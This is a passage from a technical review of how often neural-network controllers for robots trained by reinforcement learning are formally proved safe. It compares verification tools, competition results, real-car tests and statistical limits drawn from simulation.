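The loop results depend on the choice to make the controllers deterministic after training. All three algorithms act partly at random while they learn, so a robot alternating between left and right turns will sooner or later do something else, and it loses only a few steps to the loop. This may be why so many controllers never learned to avoid the alternating loop. For the same reason, a PPO or REINFORCE controller that kept drawing its actions at random could escape from a loop that traps its deterministic version forever.

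Each collision query lets six beams take any value between 0.2 and 1, independently of one another. Amir and colleagues justify this range by arguing that a robot without a map can meet any arrangement of obstacles. But Marzari and colleagues point out that a controller's actions affect which states it encounters. A robot that always turns away at half a metre may never face an obstacle at 18 centimetres, but its controller still fails the check if it would drive forward there. An algorithm could therefore score worse only because its controllers would act unsafely in states they never reach.

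In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) instead analyse the inputs in the neighbourhood of each state where the robot made an unsafe move during training. Each check is therefore based on a situation that has occurred at least once, though perhaps only under an earlier version of the controller.

### PPO against TD3

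In the study that introduced the term adversarial rate, Corsi and colleagues argue instead that such violations do not depend on the learning algorithm and are more likely a property of neural networks in general. They cite as support their results from a similar robot with 15 laser readings and continuous speed commands, trained using networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Five PPO networks had violation rates of 0.8, 1.4, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.8%, and four TD3 networks had rates of 1.0, 2.1, 4.5 and 6.5%.

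Neither algorithm produced a network without violations, so switching from one to the other does not remove the problem. The average violation rate is about 3.5% for TD3, roughly twice the 1.8% for PPO. If every TD3 network is paired with every PPO network, the TD3 network has the higher rate in 14 of the 20 pairs and the lower rate in five, with one tie. With only nine networks, this difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also be real.

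Amir and colleagues count the controllers that fail at all, while Corsi and colleagues measure each controller's violation rate, the share of the input range on which it fails. Two algorithms could produce the same number of failing controllers but very different violation rates, or the reverse. So PPO's advantage in the larger study does not contradict the inconclusive result in the smaller one. The studies also tested different pairs of algorithms.

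An older paper, *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli, 2021), compares a value-based method built on Rainbow, a descendant of the deep Q-network, with a method built on PPO. Both methods train a network to steer a simulated boat to targets among obstacles on moving water, and both add an evolutionary step that tries out randomly altered copies of the network. The table gives average violation rates in percent for the best networks from three seeds.

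| Property | Rainbow-based | PPO-based |
|---|---|---|
| Do not steer towards a near obstacle on the left | 9.3, 5.3, 0.0 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 |
| Do not steer towards a near obstacle on the right | 3.0, 4.1, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.0, 0.7 |
| Go straight between obstacles on both sides | 7.1, 6.9, 3.4 | 3.6, 6.3, 3.1 |

The PPO-based method has the lower average in each row. However, one Rainbow seed has no measured violations of the first two properties, while another violates the first on 9.3% of the range, so the seed matters at least as much as the method. The properties also differ slightly between the two methods. The Rainbow networks choose from seven steering actions, and the check compares the actions' scores. The PPO networks set the power of two motors, and the check tests whether the powers differ by enough to turn the boat. A different threshold for that difference would change only the PPO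 figures.

### The same algorithm with different results

PPO's pass rate varies a great deal between studies. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 PPO controllers on each of two navigation tasks, each with a different seed, and report that none was safe on the whole input range. In the Turtlebot study, 24 of 260 PPO controllers passed all three collision checks. The tasks and requirements differ, and the margin in the Turtlebot study made passing easier, so the two results are weak evidence of whether PPO's controllers got better or worse.

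Changing what PPO optimises can also affect how many policies pass. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained networks to steer a simulated endoscope through a colon. The network receives the camera image as a grid of 16 brightness values and chooses one of five movements. A bright edge of the image means the wall is close, and four properties forbid steering towards it. Corsi and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with Lagrangian PPO, which also counts contacts with the wall and raises the penalty for them during training until their average falls below a limit. They ran formal verification on the 300 most successful controllers from each method.

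| Forbidden movement | PPO: controllers that violate | Lagrangian PPO: controllers that violate |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 300 | 221 |
| Down | 246 | 198 |
| Left | 80 | 53 |
| Right | 167 | 161 |

Three of the Lagrangian PPO controllers satisfied all four properties, but none of the PPO controllers did. Controllers from both methods reached the end of every colon in simulation. Corsi and colleagues suggest that the controllers seldom encountered a bright upper edge during training, which would explain why all 300 PPO controllers failed the same check. If so, the robot's training experience can determine whether controllers from every seed satisfy a property. The Lagrangian penalty helped most with the property that all the PPO controllers failed, and hardly at all with the one for movement to the right.

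Recent comparisons also tend to keep the base algorithm fixed. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues benchmarks verification tools on controllers for several tasks but does not examine the choice of learning algorithm. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare seven training methods on a simulated Turtlebot, with five seeds each, but rebuild all of them around TD3. The methods differ mainly in how they treat risk. Some ignore it, some limit the average cost of coming too close to an obstacle, and others limit that cost in the worst share of runs.

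He and colleagues test only states that the controller visits, which avoids checking inputs that never arise. For each state, they allow a sensor error of 0.01 and compute guaranteed limits on the action. They then simulate nine actions from within those limits for one control period and call the state safe if none leads to a collision. Because this check only samples actions, it does not prove that every action within the limits is safe, and it does not cover what happens after that period.

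The paper's own method, which limits the cost in the worst tenth of runs, scored highest by this measure, with 99.1% of visited states safe. Plain TD3, which has no safety constraint, came second of the seven methods with 98.4%, but it crashed in 15% of its test runs. RCPO, which limits the average cost, scored lower, at 97.4%, but crashed in 4%. A run can consist almost entirely of safe states and still end in a collision, so the share of safe states is a poor guide to which training method produces the safer robot.

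## How many controllers are proved safe over time

Proofs of safety over time cover far fewer networks than the 780 in the Turtlebot study. The broadest evidence comes from the yearly competition that supplied the navigation and docking benchmarks. The competing tools settle nearly all of their test cases, but only three of the controllers are known to come from reinforcement learning. A study of a small racing car adds twelve more and includes test drives of them all.

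### The 2026 competition

In the 2026 edition, the eighth, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach attempted 12 benchmarks. Each benchmark consists of a plant, at least one controller, an initial set and a specification. The developers submit their tools to a shared server, so all running times come from the same hardware. Sasaki and colleagues do not rank the tools, and they note that the choice of benchmarks may favour some of them.

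Some benchmarks include several controllers or starting conditions, which makes 23 cases in all. On the full initial set, at least one tool proved the specification in 14 cases and found a violation in seven. The other two cases, spacecraft docking and CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), remain open. CORA's results list CartPole as verified, but the tool's developers had first shrunk each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume.

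CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that a rotating body avoids a certain region, but the result for immrax is unclear because its results table lists a violation while the accompanying text describes the same case as verified. The count of 14 includes this case because the other three tools proved it, and they hold each action constant between readings, as the benchmark requires.

The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs each. Verification tools can handle much larger networks when they don't also have to track the system being controlled.

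*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gave results for the same 12 benchmarks a year earlier. The four tools returned the same verdicts in both years. A fifth tool, NNV, took part in 2025 but not in 2026, and could not decide either of the open cases. The main change in 2026 was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its proof time for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

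The developers know these benchmarks well and tune their tools for them. CORA's developers adjusted its parameters for every benchmark, and JuliaReach's developers chose error tolerances and divisions of the initial set case by case. The verdicts therefore show what experts can prove when they have time to tune their own tools. Someone running the same tools with default settings on a new controller might prove less.

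### Where the networks come from

The 23 cases involve 16 controllers. This count treats the nine networks of VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system, as one controller. The table groups the controllers by training method.

| Training | Controllers | Proved | Violated | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation or other supervised learning | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
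| Not stated | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Most of the networks in the first row copy an existing controller. The pendulum and airplane benchmarks use behaviour cloning, in which a network learns from examples to reproduce another controller's actions. Three more networks derive from model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead using the equations of the controlled system and carries out only the start of each plan. These networks steer a simple vehicle, steady a cart on a spring and keep a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The network for the rotating body reproduces a known nonlinear controller.

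Copying does not guarantee safety. The airplane's network violates its specification within seven control periods when every uncertain state variable starts at its highest value.

VerticalCAS is a borderline case. Julian and Kochenderfer began with a reward that penalises near collisions and unnecessary or contradictory advice to the pilot. They then used value iteration, which makes the same kind of update as DDQN but stores its estimates in a table and uses known transition probabilities instead of experience from trial and error. They trained the nine networks by supervised learning to reproduce the table. They built their mountain-car controller the same way, so its proof is not evidence about trial-and-error training either.

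The "mixed" entry in the table is VerticalCAS, with three cases proved and five violated.

The competition reports for 2025 and 2026 do not name a training method for CartPole, for the quadrotor drone or for two of the three networks that steady the cart on a spring. *POLAR* (2021), which describes a verification tool, trained a network for each of its two hardest tests, a quadrotor and a rotating body. In the competition, the rotating-body network imitates a known controller, so the quadrotor network may too, but this is a guess.

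### Verdicts on the reinforcement-learned controllers

Sasaki and colleagues identify only three controllers as trained by reinforcement learning. One steers the docking spacecraft, and the other two perform the navigation task. Of these two, the standard controller was trained in the usual way, while the robust controller was trained using whole sets of states to make verification easier. The table gives the verification results for the full initial sets.

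| Controller | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking | Unknown | No result listed | No result listed | Unknown |
| Navigation, standard | Verified | Verified | No result listed | Not verified |
| Navigation, robust | Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified |

The immrax proof for the robust controller applies to a robot whose action changes continuously, so only three of the four proofs in the last row cover the benchmark as stated. Missing results are also hard to interpret, because the developers may have tried the case and failed, or may not have tried it.

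Tools in the competition settled 21 of its 23 cases, or 91%, but in seven of those they found a violation, so the controller failed. VerticalCAS alone accounts for eight of the 23 cases. The 91% also isn't specific to reinforcement learning, because most of the controllers with a stated origin were trained by supervised learning, which gives the network a target action or value for each example instead of a reward.

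Two of the three controllers trained by reinforcement learning have been proved safe. If the robust controller is excluded because its developers trained it to be verifiable, the count is one of two. Each controller is a single network, and Sasaki and colleagues do not say how many others the developers trained or how they chose these. Training with the same settings but a different random seed could have produced a network that crashes, or one that every tool verifies easily.

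### A racing car with a laser scanner

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, came closer to measuring a pass rate. They trained networks to steer a small autonomous racing car, the F1/10, around a square track made of hallways. The car drives with constant throttle and reaches about 2.4 metres per second. Ten times a second, a network receives distance readings from a laser scanner (LiDAR) and sets a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way.

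Like the Turtlebot, the car has no map and receives only sensor readings. The hallways make it possible to calculate those readings from the car's position and heading, because every laser ray ends at one of a few straight walls. If a wall is at distance $d$ and a ray makes an angle $\varphi$ with the shortest line to that wall, the reading is

$$y = \frac{d}{\cos\varphi}.$$

This formula makes a small uncertainty in the car's heading much larger for some rays. If a wall is 0.75 metres away and the car turns by one degree, the length of a ray pointing straight at the wall changes by about a tenth of a millimetre, while a ray 80 degrees from that direction lengthens from 4.32 to 4.79 metres. Near a corner, the same ray may hit either of two walls, depending on the car's exact position. The tool must then follow both possibilities, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the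 number of rays.

The specification requires the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, or 70 decisions. That is long enough for the car to reach top speed, take the first turn and get about halfway down the next hallway. The initial set is a strip 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the hallway.

Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks with DDPG and TD3. The reward was 10 for each step without a crash and −100 for a crash, with a penalty for sharp steering outside the turns. They added the penalty because they expected smoother controllers to be easier to verify. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 tanh neurons. They trained twelve controllers with 21 laser rays as input, three for each combination of algorithm and size. They also trained four TD3 controllers with 41 or 61 rays.

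Verisig was the only tool in which the laser model could be expressed. It converts the network into equations of the same kind as the plant's and analyses the two together. To keep the errors small, the strip of starting positions was cut into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, and each was analysed separately. If this failed, the pieces were narrowed to 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres. A controller was abandoned if the analysis of the smallest pieces was still running after ten hours.

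Verisig proved all six controllers trained with TD3 safe and four of the six trained with DDPG, leaving the other two undecided. This alone is weak evidence for TD3, since two undecided results placed at random among the twelve controllers would both land on DDPG 23% of the time. The widths of the pieces are stronger evidence. All six TD3 controllers passed with the widest pieces, but only one DDPG controller did. A split this favourable to TD3 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Simulated runs of two DDPG controllers that had needed narrower pieces or had failed in earlier attempts also varied widely with small changes in the starting position, so these networks really were more sensitive.

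The number of controllers proved safe depends on the version of the study. In a 2019 preprint, Ivanov and colleagues reported proofs for only seven of the twelve controllers (58%), two trained with DDPG and five with TD3, for the same track, strip and specification. The software crashed in one of the five failures. The pass rate in the later version is 83%, and neither version explains the difference. The test-drive results are identical in both versions for eleven of the twelve controllers, which suggests that most of the networks stayed the same and that the tool or its settings changed.

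With 41 rays and 64 neurons per layer, Verisig finished 98 of the 100 pieces. The last two were still running after 24 hours, leaving a total of four millimetres of the strip unproved. Verisig proved none of the three larger combinations. Ivanov and colleagues put the limit at around 40 rays, while a full scan from the car's sensor has 1,081. No controller with more than 21 rays, about 2% of a full scan, was completely proved safe in this study.

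The network accounted for about a tenth of the running time, and the car's motion and the laser model accounted for the rest. Ivanov and colleagues report average times per piece. Multiplying these by the number of pieces gives between about 53 and 466 processor-hours for each controller that passed.

### The same networks on the real car

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car with each of the twelve controllers, ten times in each of two settings. The hallways had the same dimensions as in the proof. In the first setting, they covered most of the reflective surfaces, which can deflect a laser ray so that the wall seems to be missing. In the second, they left the hallway as it was. The table gives the number of runs, out of ten, in which the car did not hit a wall.

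| Algorithm and neurons per layer | Width of pieces in the proof | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, ordinary hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 | 0.2 cm | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG, 64 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG, 64 | No proof | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 | 0.2 cm | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 | 0.2 cm | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG, 128 | No proof | 9 | 0 |
| TD3, 64 | 0.5 cm | 8 | 9 |
| TD3, 64 | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 64 | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
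| TD3, 128 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 5 |
| TD3, 128 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |

With the reflections covered, 109 of 120 runs were safe. The ten proved controllers crashed in 10 of 100 runs, and the two unproved ones crashed in 1 of 20. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour in this setting, but the runs do not show that proved controllers drive more safely than unproved ones. The results do support the team's laser model, which also predicted more than 90% of undisturbed readings to within five centimetres.

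In the ordinary hallway, only 72 of 120 runs were safe, and one of the proved DDPG controllers crashed every time. The proof assumes that every ray returns the distance to a wall, so these crashes don't contradict it. To test whether missing rays could explain the crashes, Ivanov and colleagues removed five random rays near the turn in simulation. Four of the controllers were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of the simulated runs. In the real hallway, the same four were safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten.

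With missing rays, TD3 controllers were safe in 50 of 60 runs, compared with 22 for DDPG. TD3 controllers also passed with the widest pieces. Sensitivity to the starting position and to faulty readings may therefore have a common cause, although twelve networks on one track are too few to establish this. Ivanov and colleagues tried to train a controller that could handle the missing rays but did not succeed with either algorithm.

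### What a pass rate has to specify

Ten of twelve racing controllers passed verification, compared with two of 780 Turtlebot controllers. The racing controllers aren't necessarily safer, because their proof covers only one track, a narrow strip of starting positions and seven seconds of driving, while the Turtlebot's collision checks cover almost any arrangement of obstacles around the robot.

A meaningful pass rate needs a defined population of controllers, such as all the networks PPO produces from 100 seeds with fixed settings. It also needs a fixed specification, initial set, tool and time limit, because changing any of these can change the rate.

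Whether a controller is proved safe depends partly on how strict its specification is. The competition has two controllers for the double pendulum, labelled "less robust" and "more robust", which start from the same initial set. Tools proved the less robust one safe and found a violation by the more robust one. But the more robust controller has to keep every angle and angular velocity between −1.5 and 1.5, while the less robust one is allowed −1.7 to 2, so these results do not show which controller is better.

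VerticalCAS has received opposite verdicts for a similar reason. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that it prevents near collisions, which they define as two aircraft coming within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They divided the possible encounters into 3.65 million cells and spent 175 processor-hours checking the networks. The competition starts with the aircraft 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation and requires them to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds. Any violation therefore occurs at least 15 seconds before the aircraft would lose horizontal separation, so the five violations are not near collisions by the original definition.

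The original proof also depends on assumptions about the pilot. It no longer holds if the pilot may accelerate at up to half the strength of gravity or react up to three seconds late. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof for late reactions by preventing the system from reversing its advice more than once.

The initial set can differ just as much between studies of the same task. Wang and colleagues' docking problem starts from positions in a square of side 2, with a single starting velocity, and runs for 120 control steps. The competition's version starts from a square of side 36, which has 324 times the area, with a range of velocities, and runs for 40 steps. "Docking verified" would therefore mean very different things in the two cases.

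What "verified" means can depend on the tool. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) includes GoTube, which encloses the trajectories with a confidence level that the user chooses. This lets it handle larger initial sets and longer horizons, but a result at 95% confidence, for example, could still be wrong in a way that a formal proof rules out. A count that combined GoTube's results with CORA's would therefore mix statistical guarantees with formal ones.

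Once these conditions are fixed, the three verdicts belong in separate counts. If a tool verifies $V$ of $N$ controllers and falsifies $F$, then

$$\frac{V}{N}\ \le\ \text{share that meets the specification}\ \le\ 1-\frac{F}{N}.$$

For the racing car, $V=10$, $F=0$ and $N=12$, so between 83% and 100% of these controllers meet the specification in the model.

The small sample of twelve controllers adds a second uncertainty to any prediction of how many new ones would pass. If the twelve were independent draws from a single population, a 95% confidence interval for the share that Verisig can prove safe would run from about 52% to 98%. But they come from two algorithms and two network sizes, with three controllers for each combination, so the study provides even less evidence about any one combination.

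About 100 controllers from one recipe would narrow the interval to roughly ten percentage points on either side. If each took as much processor time as the successful racing-car proofs, the total would be between 5,300 and 46,600 processor-hours, or three days to three and a half weeks on an 80-core machine like the one Ivanov and colleagues used. Controllers that fail would add to this because they take the tool the longest to check.

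## Why simulation and verification disagree

Simulations of the docking spacecraft look correct, yet no tool has proved that it obeys its speed limit. When simulation and verification disagree like this, the controller may fail in rare cases that the simulated runs missed, and then it has to change. Alternatively, the tool's bounds may be too loose, or the simulator and the tool may use different equations. In those cases the controller may be fine, and the problem is in the proof or the model.

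### Failures that random runs miss

Corsi and colleagues looked for rare failures in the grid world described earlier, where a robot collides only if it moves into a cell that its sensors report as occupied. They trained controllers with PPO from five seeds and kept five versions from each, 25 in all. Each controller ran for 500 episodes of 200 to 300 steps, or about 120,000 actions, and none collided. ProVe then found violating inputs for all 25.

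These inputs fill only a small part of the input range. Corsi and colleagues list a rate between 0.05 and 0.09 for each seed, without a unit. The figures are probably percentages, because the same measure reaches 6.5 for their navigation robot and a share cannot exceed 1. The success rates are also slightly inconsistent, since the stated minimum is 95% but four of the five seeds average between 91% and 94%. The unsuccessful runs got stuck in endless loops, which Corsi and colleagues do not count as unsafe.

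If the robot had received all inputs equally often, even such a small share should have caused collisions in the test. The 0.05% rate covers only inputs with an obstacle next to the robot. Even if only a tenth of a controller's 120,000 actions took place beside an obstacle, it would make about six violations on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.25%. All 25 controllers had none. The inputs a controller receives are therefore not an even sample of its input range. Its own actions determine where it goes next, and training has probably corrected it most often in the places it visits most.

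Corsi and colleagues tested whether the violations matter by starting new runs close to the violating inputs. In the grid world, between 1.1% and 2.1% of these runs ended in a collision. In the navigation task, five PPO controllers collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary runs and in 17% to 23% of runs that started near a violating input. The violations can cause collisions, but the experiment doesn't show how often a robot that starts elsewhere reaches such a position.

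Each network also has its own violating inputs. When Corsi and colleagues started four of the navigation controllers near the violating inputs of the fifth, the four collided in only 1% to 3% of runs, about as often as in ordinary tests. Starting positions that are hard for one network are therefore a poor test of another, even if the two differ only in their random seed.

### What a clean test rules out

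Suppose a controller fails with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent. The chance that $N$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If a controller completes a thousand independent simulation runs without a failure, its failure probability is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. With any higher failure probability, at least one failure would have appeared with more than 95% probability. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

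For the grid world, $N = 120{,}000$ would give a limit of 0.0025% per action if the actions were independent, but each action in an episode affects the next state. Counting the 500 episodes instead gives a limit of 0.6% per episode. Pooling the runs of all 25 controllers would not tighten the limit for any one of them, because each is a different network.

The limit holds only for starting states and disturbances drawn the same way as in the test. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that conclusions from simulation depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent real operation. For example, a thousand runs without a failure from the middle of a corridor are little evidence about runs that start beside a wall.

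The calculation also assumes that the researcher chose the controller before the test. If 1,000 controllers each crash in 1% of runs, about seven of them will complete 500 runs without a crash. Someone who keeps those seven and applies the formula will conclude that each crashes in at most 0.6% of runs, when the true rate is 1%. Testing the selected controllers on a fresh set of runs avoids this error.

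Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, build a sampling test of this kind into training. They search for very small networks, with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons, that can balance a pole on a cart or fly a quadrotor. They test each candidate on randomly drawn starting states and disturbances, add any failing case to the training set and resume the search. A candidate that passes has a failure probability of at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$. By the same derivation as above, this takes

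$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

clean runs, or 459 if both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are 1%. The number does not depend on how many state variables the plant has, which makes the method practical for a quadrotor with twelve. Cao and colleagues call the resulting controllers "statistically verified". This is weaker than a formal proof, which allows no failing start at all.

### Proofs that bad runs exist

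Some failures are so rare that only a directed search is likely to find them. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) searched for runs that score badly for a very long time, then proved that such runs exist. Their controllers had to swing a pendulum or a pole on a cart upright and keep it there. They studied networks trained with TD3, smaller networks that imitate those, and short formulas that map the state directly to an action.

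An evolutionary algorithm first looks for the starting state with the highest penalty. If the run seems to repeat itself, Cyranka and colleagues try to prove that it is a periodic orbit, meaning that the state returns exactly to an earlier value and the cycle continues forever. They treat all $m$ states of the cycle as unknowns in one system of equations,

$$x_1 = g(x_0),\quad x_2 = g(x_1),\quad \dots,\quad x_0 = g(x_{m-1}),$$

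where $g$ is one step of the closed loop. Newton's method gives an approximate solution. The program then uses interval arithmetic to check that a further correction moves this solution by at most $Y$, and that the correction shrinks distances between nearby candidates by a factor $Z<1$. If this holds in a large enough neighbourhood, an exact orbit must exist within $Y/(1-Z)$ of the approximate one. With $Y=10^{-10}$ and $Z=0.5$, for example, the true orbit is at most $2\times10^{-10}$ away. Solving for all the states together largely avoids the error growth of a step-by-step enclosure.

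One pendulum formula scored −207 on average in the simulator used for training, compared with −149 for the TD3 network. Cyranka and colleagues proved that, in the same simulator, this formula has an orbit on which the pendulum never settles upright. For another run with a formula of the same length, they list a total reward of −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps. This equals $-\pi^2$ per step, the reward for a pendulum that hangs straight down without moving. The formulas output zero torque in that position, so the search apparently found a start from which the controller never lifts the pendulum.

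The TD3 networks did better. For the pendulum, the search found no stable periodic orbit, and the worst run scored about −820 over 1,000 steps. For the cart and pole, Cyranka and colleagues proved a periodic orbit for a network with hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons, but on this orbit the system wobbles slightly instead of coming to rest. They proved severe failures only for the formulas and the small imitating networks. These failures show that a controller with a good average score can still have a run that never recovers, but they are weaker evidence that networks trained directly by reinforcement learning often have such runs.

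### Bounds that are too loose

JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor benchmark's controller, even though the controller is safe. CORA verified it in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach did so in 58 minutes after splitting the initial set into 1,024 pieces. These proofs rule out any unsafe run, so JuliaReach's failure must come from its loose bounds.

On the double pendulum with the "less robust" controller, CORA returned "unknown", while CROWN-Reach found a proof with 225 pieces and JuliaReach found one with 72.

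The docking benchmark is harder to explain because no tool has a proof. CORA's simulated runs stay stable, but its computed set explodes as errors from one control period feed into the next. The plant itself is linear. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, the only nonlinear specification in the competition:

$$\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}\ \le\ 0.2+0.002054\sqrt{x^2+y^2}.$$

This explanation is probably incomplete. JuliaReach proved the same inequality once its developers had halved the range of starting velocities, so the tool can handle the formula. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* also proves this inequality for three controllers trained with PPO. The proofs cover a larger set of starting positions than in the competition, with the same range of velocities, and continue for more than 850 steps until the craft has docked. One of the three controllers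 passed without repair. These controllers divide the state space into cells and output a constant action in each cell, so verifying them doesn't require bounding a network's output over a range of states.

The nonlinear formula also causes no loss of precision at time zero. A tool that bounds speed and distance separately compares the highest speed with the smallest distance, and in the initial set both occur in the same state, with the craft at (70, 70) and moving at 0.28 metres per second along each axis.

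In that state, however, the craft's speed is 0.396 metres per second, only about 0.007 below the limit of 0.403. The craft has a mass of 12 kilograms, so an error of 0.06 newtons in each component of its thrust can use up the margin within the first second, unless the controller is braking. Halving the starting velocities raises the smallest margin to 0.205 and makes the initial set smaller, which slows the growth of errors. JuliaReach's success with the smaller set doesn't show which change mattered more, but the small margin and the size of the original set are both more plausible obstacles than the nonlinear formula alone.

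The competition's docking controller may still be unsafe. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* reports that it obeyed the limit in all 1,000 test runs from the larger initial set, but broke it in 4.8% of runs from a circle 130 metres around the target. By the $3/N$ rule, the 1,000 successful runs limit the failure probability for random starts in the larger set to 0.3%, but they don't prove that every start in that set is safe.

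### Different equations

Simulation and verification can also disagree when both are correct. The single pendulum, for example, meets its specification if the controller holds each torque for 0.05 seconds, but not if the torque varies continuously, as it does in immrax.

The simple system $\dot x = u$ with controller $u=-x$, starting from $x=1$, shows how holding an action can change whether a requirement is met. If the controller holds its first action for half a second, the state moves at a constant rate of −1 and reaches 0.5. If the action varies continuously, the state slows as $x$ shrinks and reaches only $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$. A requirement that $x$ be at most 0.55 after half a second is therefore met only when the controller holds its action. But if it holds each action for more than two seconds, the state overshoots zero by more each time and diverges, whereas with a continuously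 varying action it always converges.

Continuous action may also matter for the rotating body benchmark, where immrax's results table lists a violation but the accompanying text conflicts with it. Sasaki and colleagues say in their closing discussion that continuous action can change this benchmark's outcome. That supports the table, but only a new run of immrax could settle the question.

Simulators also differ in how they approximate motion. The pendulum simulator used by Cyranka and colleagues advances in steps of 0.05 seconds. It updates the speed first and uses the new speed to update the angle (semi-implicit Euler), whereas the explicit Euler method uses the old speed. In the original simulator, a formula that other researchers had published brought the pendulum upright in all 100 runs. When Cyranka and colleagues switched to the explicit method or halved the time step, some runs kept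 oscillating.

They proved that this formula has bad periodic orbits under both methods with steps as short as 0.001 seconds. The proofs cover only these step-by-step simulators, but shorter steps follow the continuous motion more closely, so the continuous pendulum probably has such an orbit too. In that case, the training simulator was too coarse to reveal the failure, and a verification tool that encloses the continuous motion would correctly reject the formula. Switching to the explicit method lowered the formula's score from −150 to −703 but changed the TD3 network's average score only from −149 to −138.

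### An unresolved case

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* also describes a disagreement whose cause is still unknown. In the Car2D task, a car has to pass two obstacles and reach a goal region. Its controller, trained with TD3, chooses an acceleration and a turning rate once a second. The state space is divided into 40,000 cells, and the controller chooses the same action everywhere within a cell. In 1,000 random runs the car never hit anything, but the set of states the verifier computed overlapped the unsafe region at the third step.

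By the $3/N$ rule, up to 0.3% of random starts could still lead to a crash. The timing is consistent with a real collision. The car starts at nearly one metre per second, with the first obstacle about two to three metres away and almost directly ahead. From the closest starts, it draws level with the obstacle after about two seconds, so a late turn would cause a crash in the third second.

Loose bounds could produce the same overlap. To cover the motion between decisions, the tool cuts each second into shorter parts. For each part, it widens the set in every direction, regardless of the car's heading, by the greatest distance the car could travel. If a part lasts 0.1 seconds, this adds about 10 centimetres on each side, so the tool reports a possible collision even when the car would clear the obstacle by 5 centimetres. The paper describes its bounds as relatively coarse and leaves both explanations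 open.

Changing 39 cells repaired the controller, and the new version passed verification. The repair removed the overlap but did not show whether the original controller could crash. A finer check of the original should be feasible. The action is constant within each cell, so the initial set divides into finitely many pieces, each with a fixed sequence of three actions. Within each piece, an explicit formula gives the car's position at any time.

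Simulation scores also predicted proof outcomes poorly for the docking controllers in the same paper. One controller never failed in testing but needed changes to five cells before the proof succeeded. Another failed in 4.4% of runs from the 130-metre circle but needed no changes, because the proof covers only the initial set and the controller never failed from there.

### Telling the causes apart

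The following procedure separates the possible causes, starting with the cheapest check:

1. Run the simulator and the tool's equations from the same few starting states and compare the results step by step. A difference larger than rounding error means that the equations differ. The usual suspects are the time step, the holding of actions and the scaling of the network's output. In one competition benchmark, for instance, the user has to subtract 10 from the output to get the action.
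2. Identify the starting states whose computed sets overlap the unsafe region. Search among them for a violation with an optimiser that steers runs towards the unsafe region, since random draws can easily miss it.
3. If the search finds a violation, recompute that run with guaranteed error bounds. If the bounds confirm it, the specification is false. If they do not, the violation may come from the simulator's own errors.
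4. If the search finds nothing, split these starting states into smaller pieces and measure how the overlap changes.
5. If the overlap persists, try a tool that represents sets differently. If that fails as well, the verdict remains "unknown".

The earlier example $x_{k+1}=x_k+u_k$ with $u_k=-0.5x_k$ shows what to look for in step 4. Starting from $[-1,1]$, the true maximum of $x$ after one step is 0.5. A tool that passes only ranges between the network and the plant computes the following upper limits.

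| Equal pieces | Computed upper limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.625 |
| 16 | 0.5625 |

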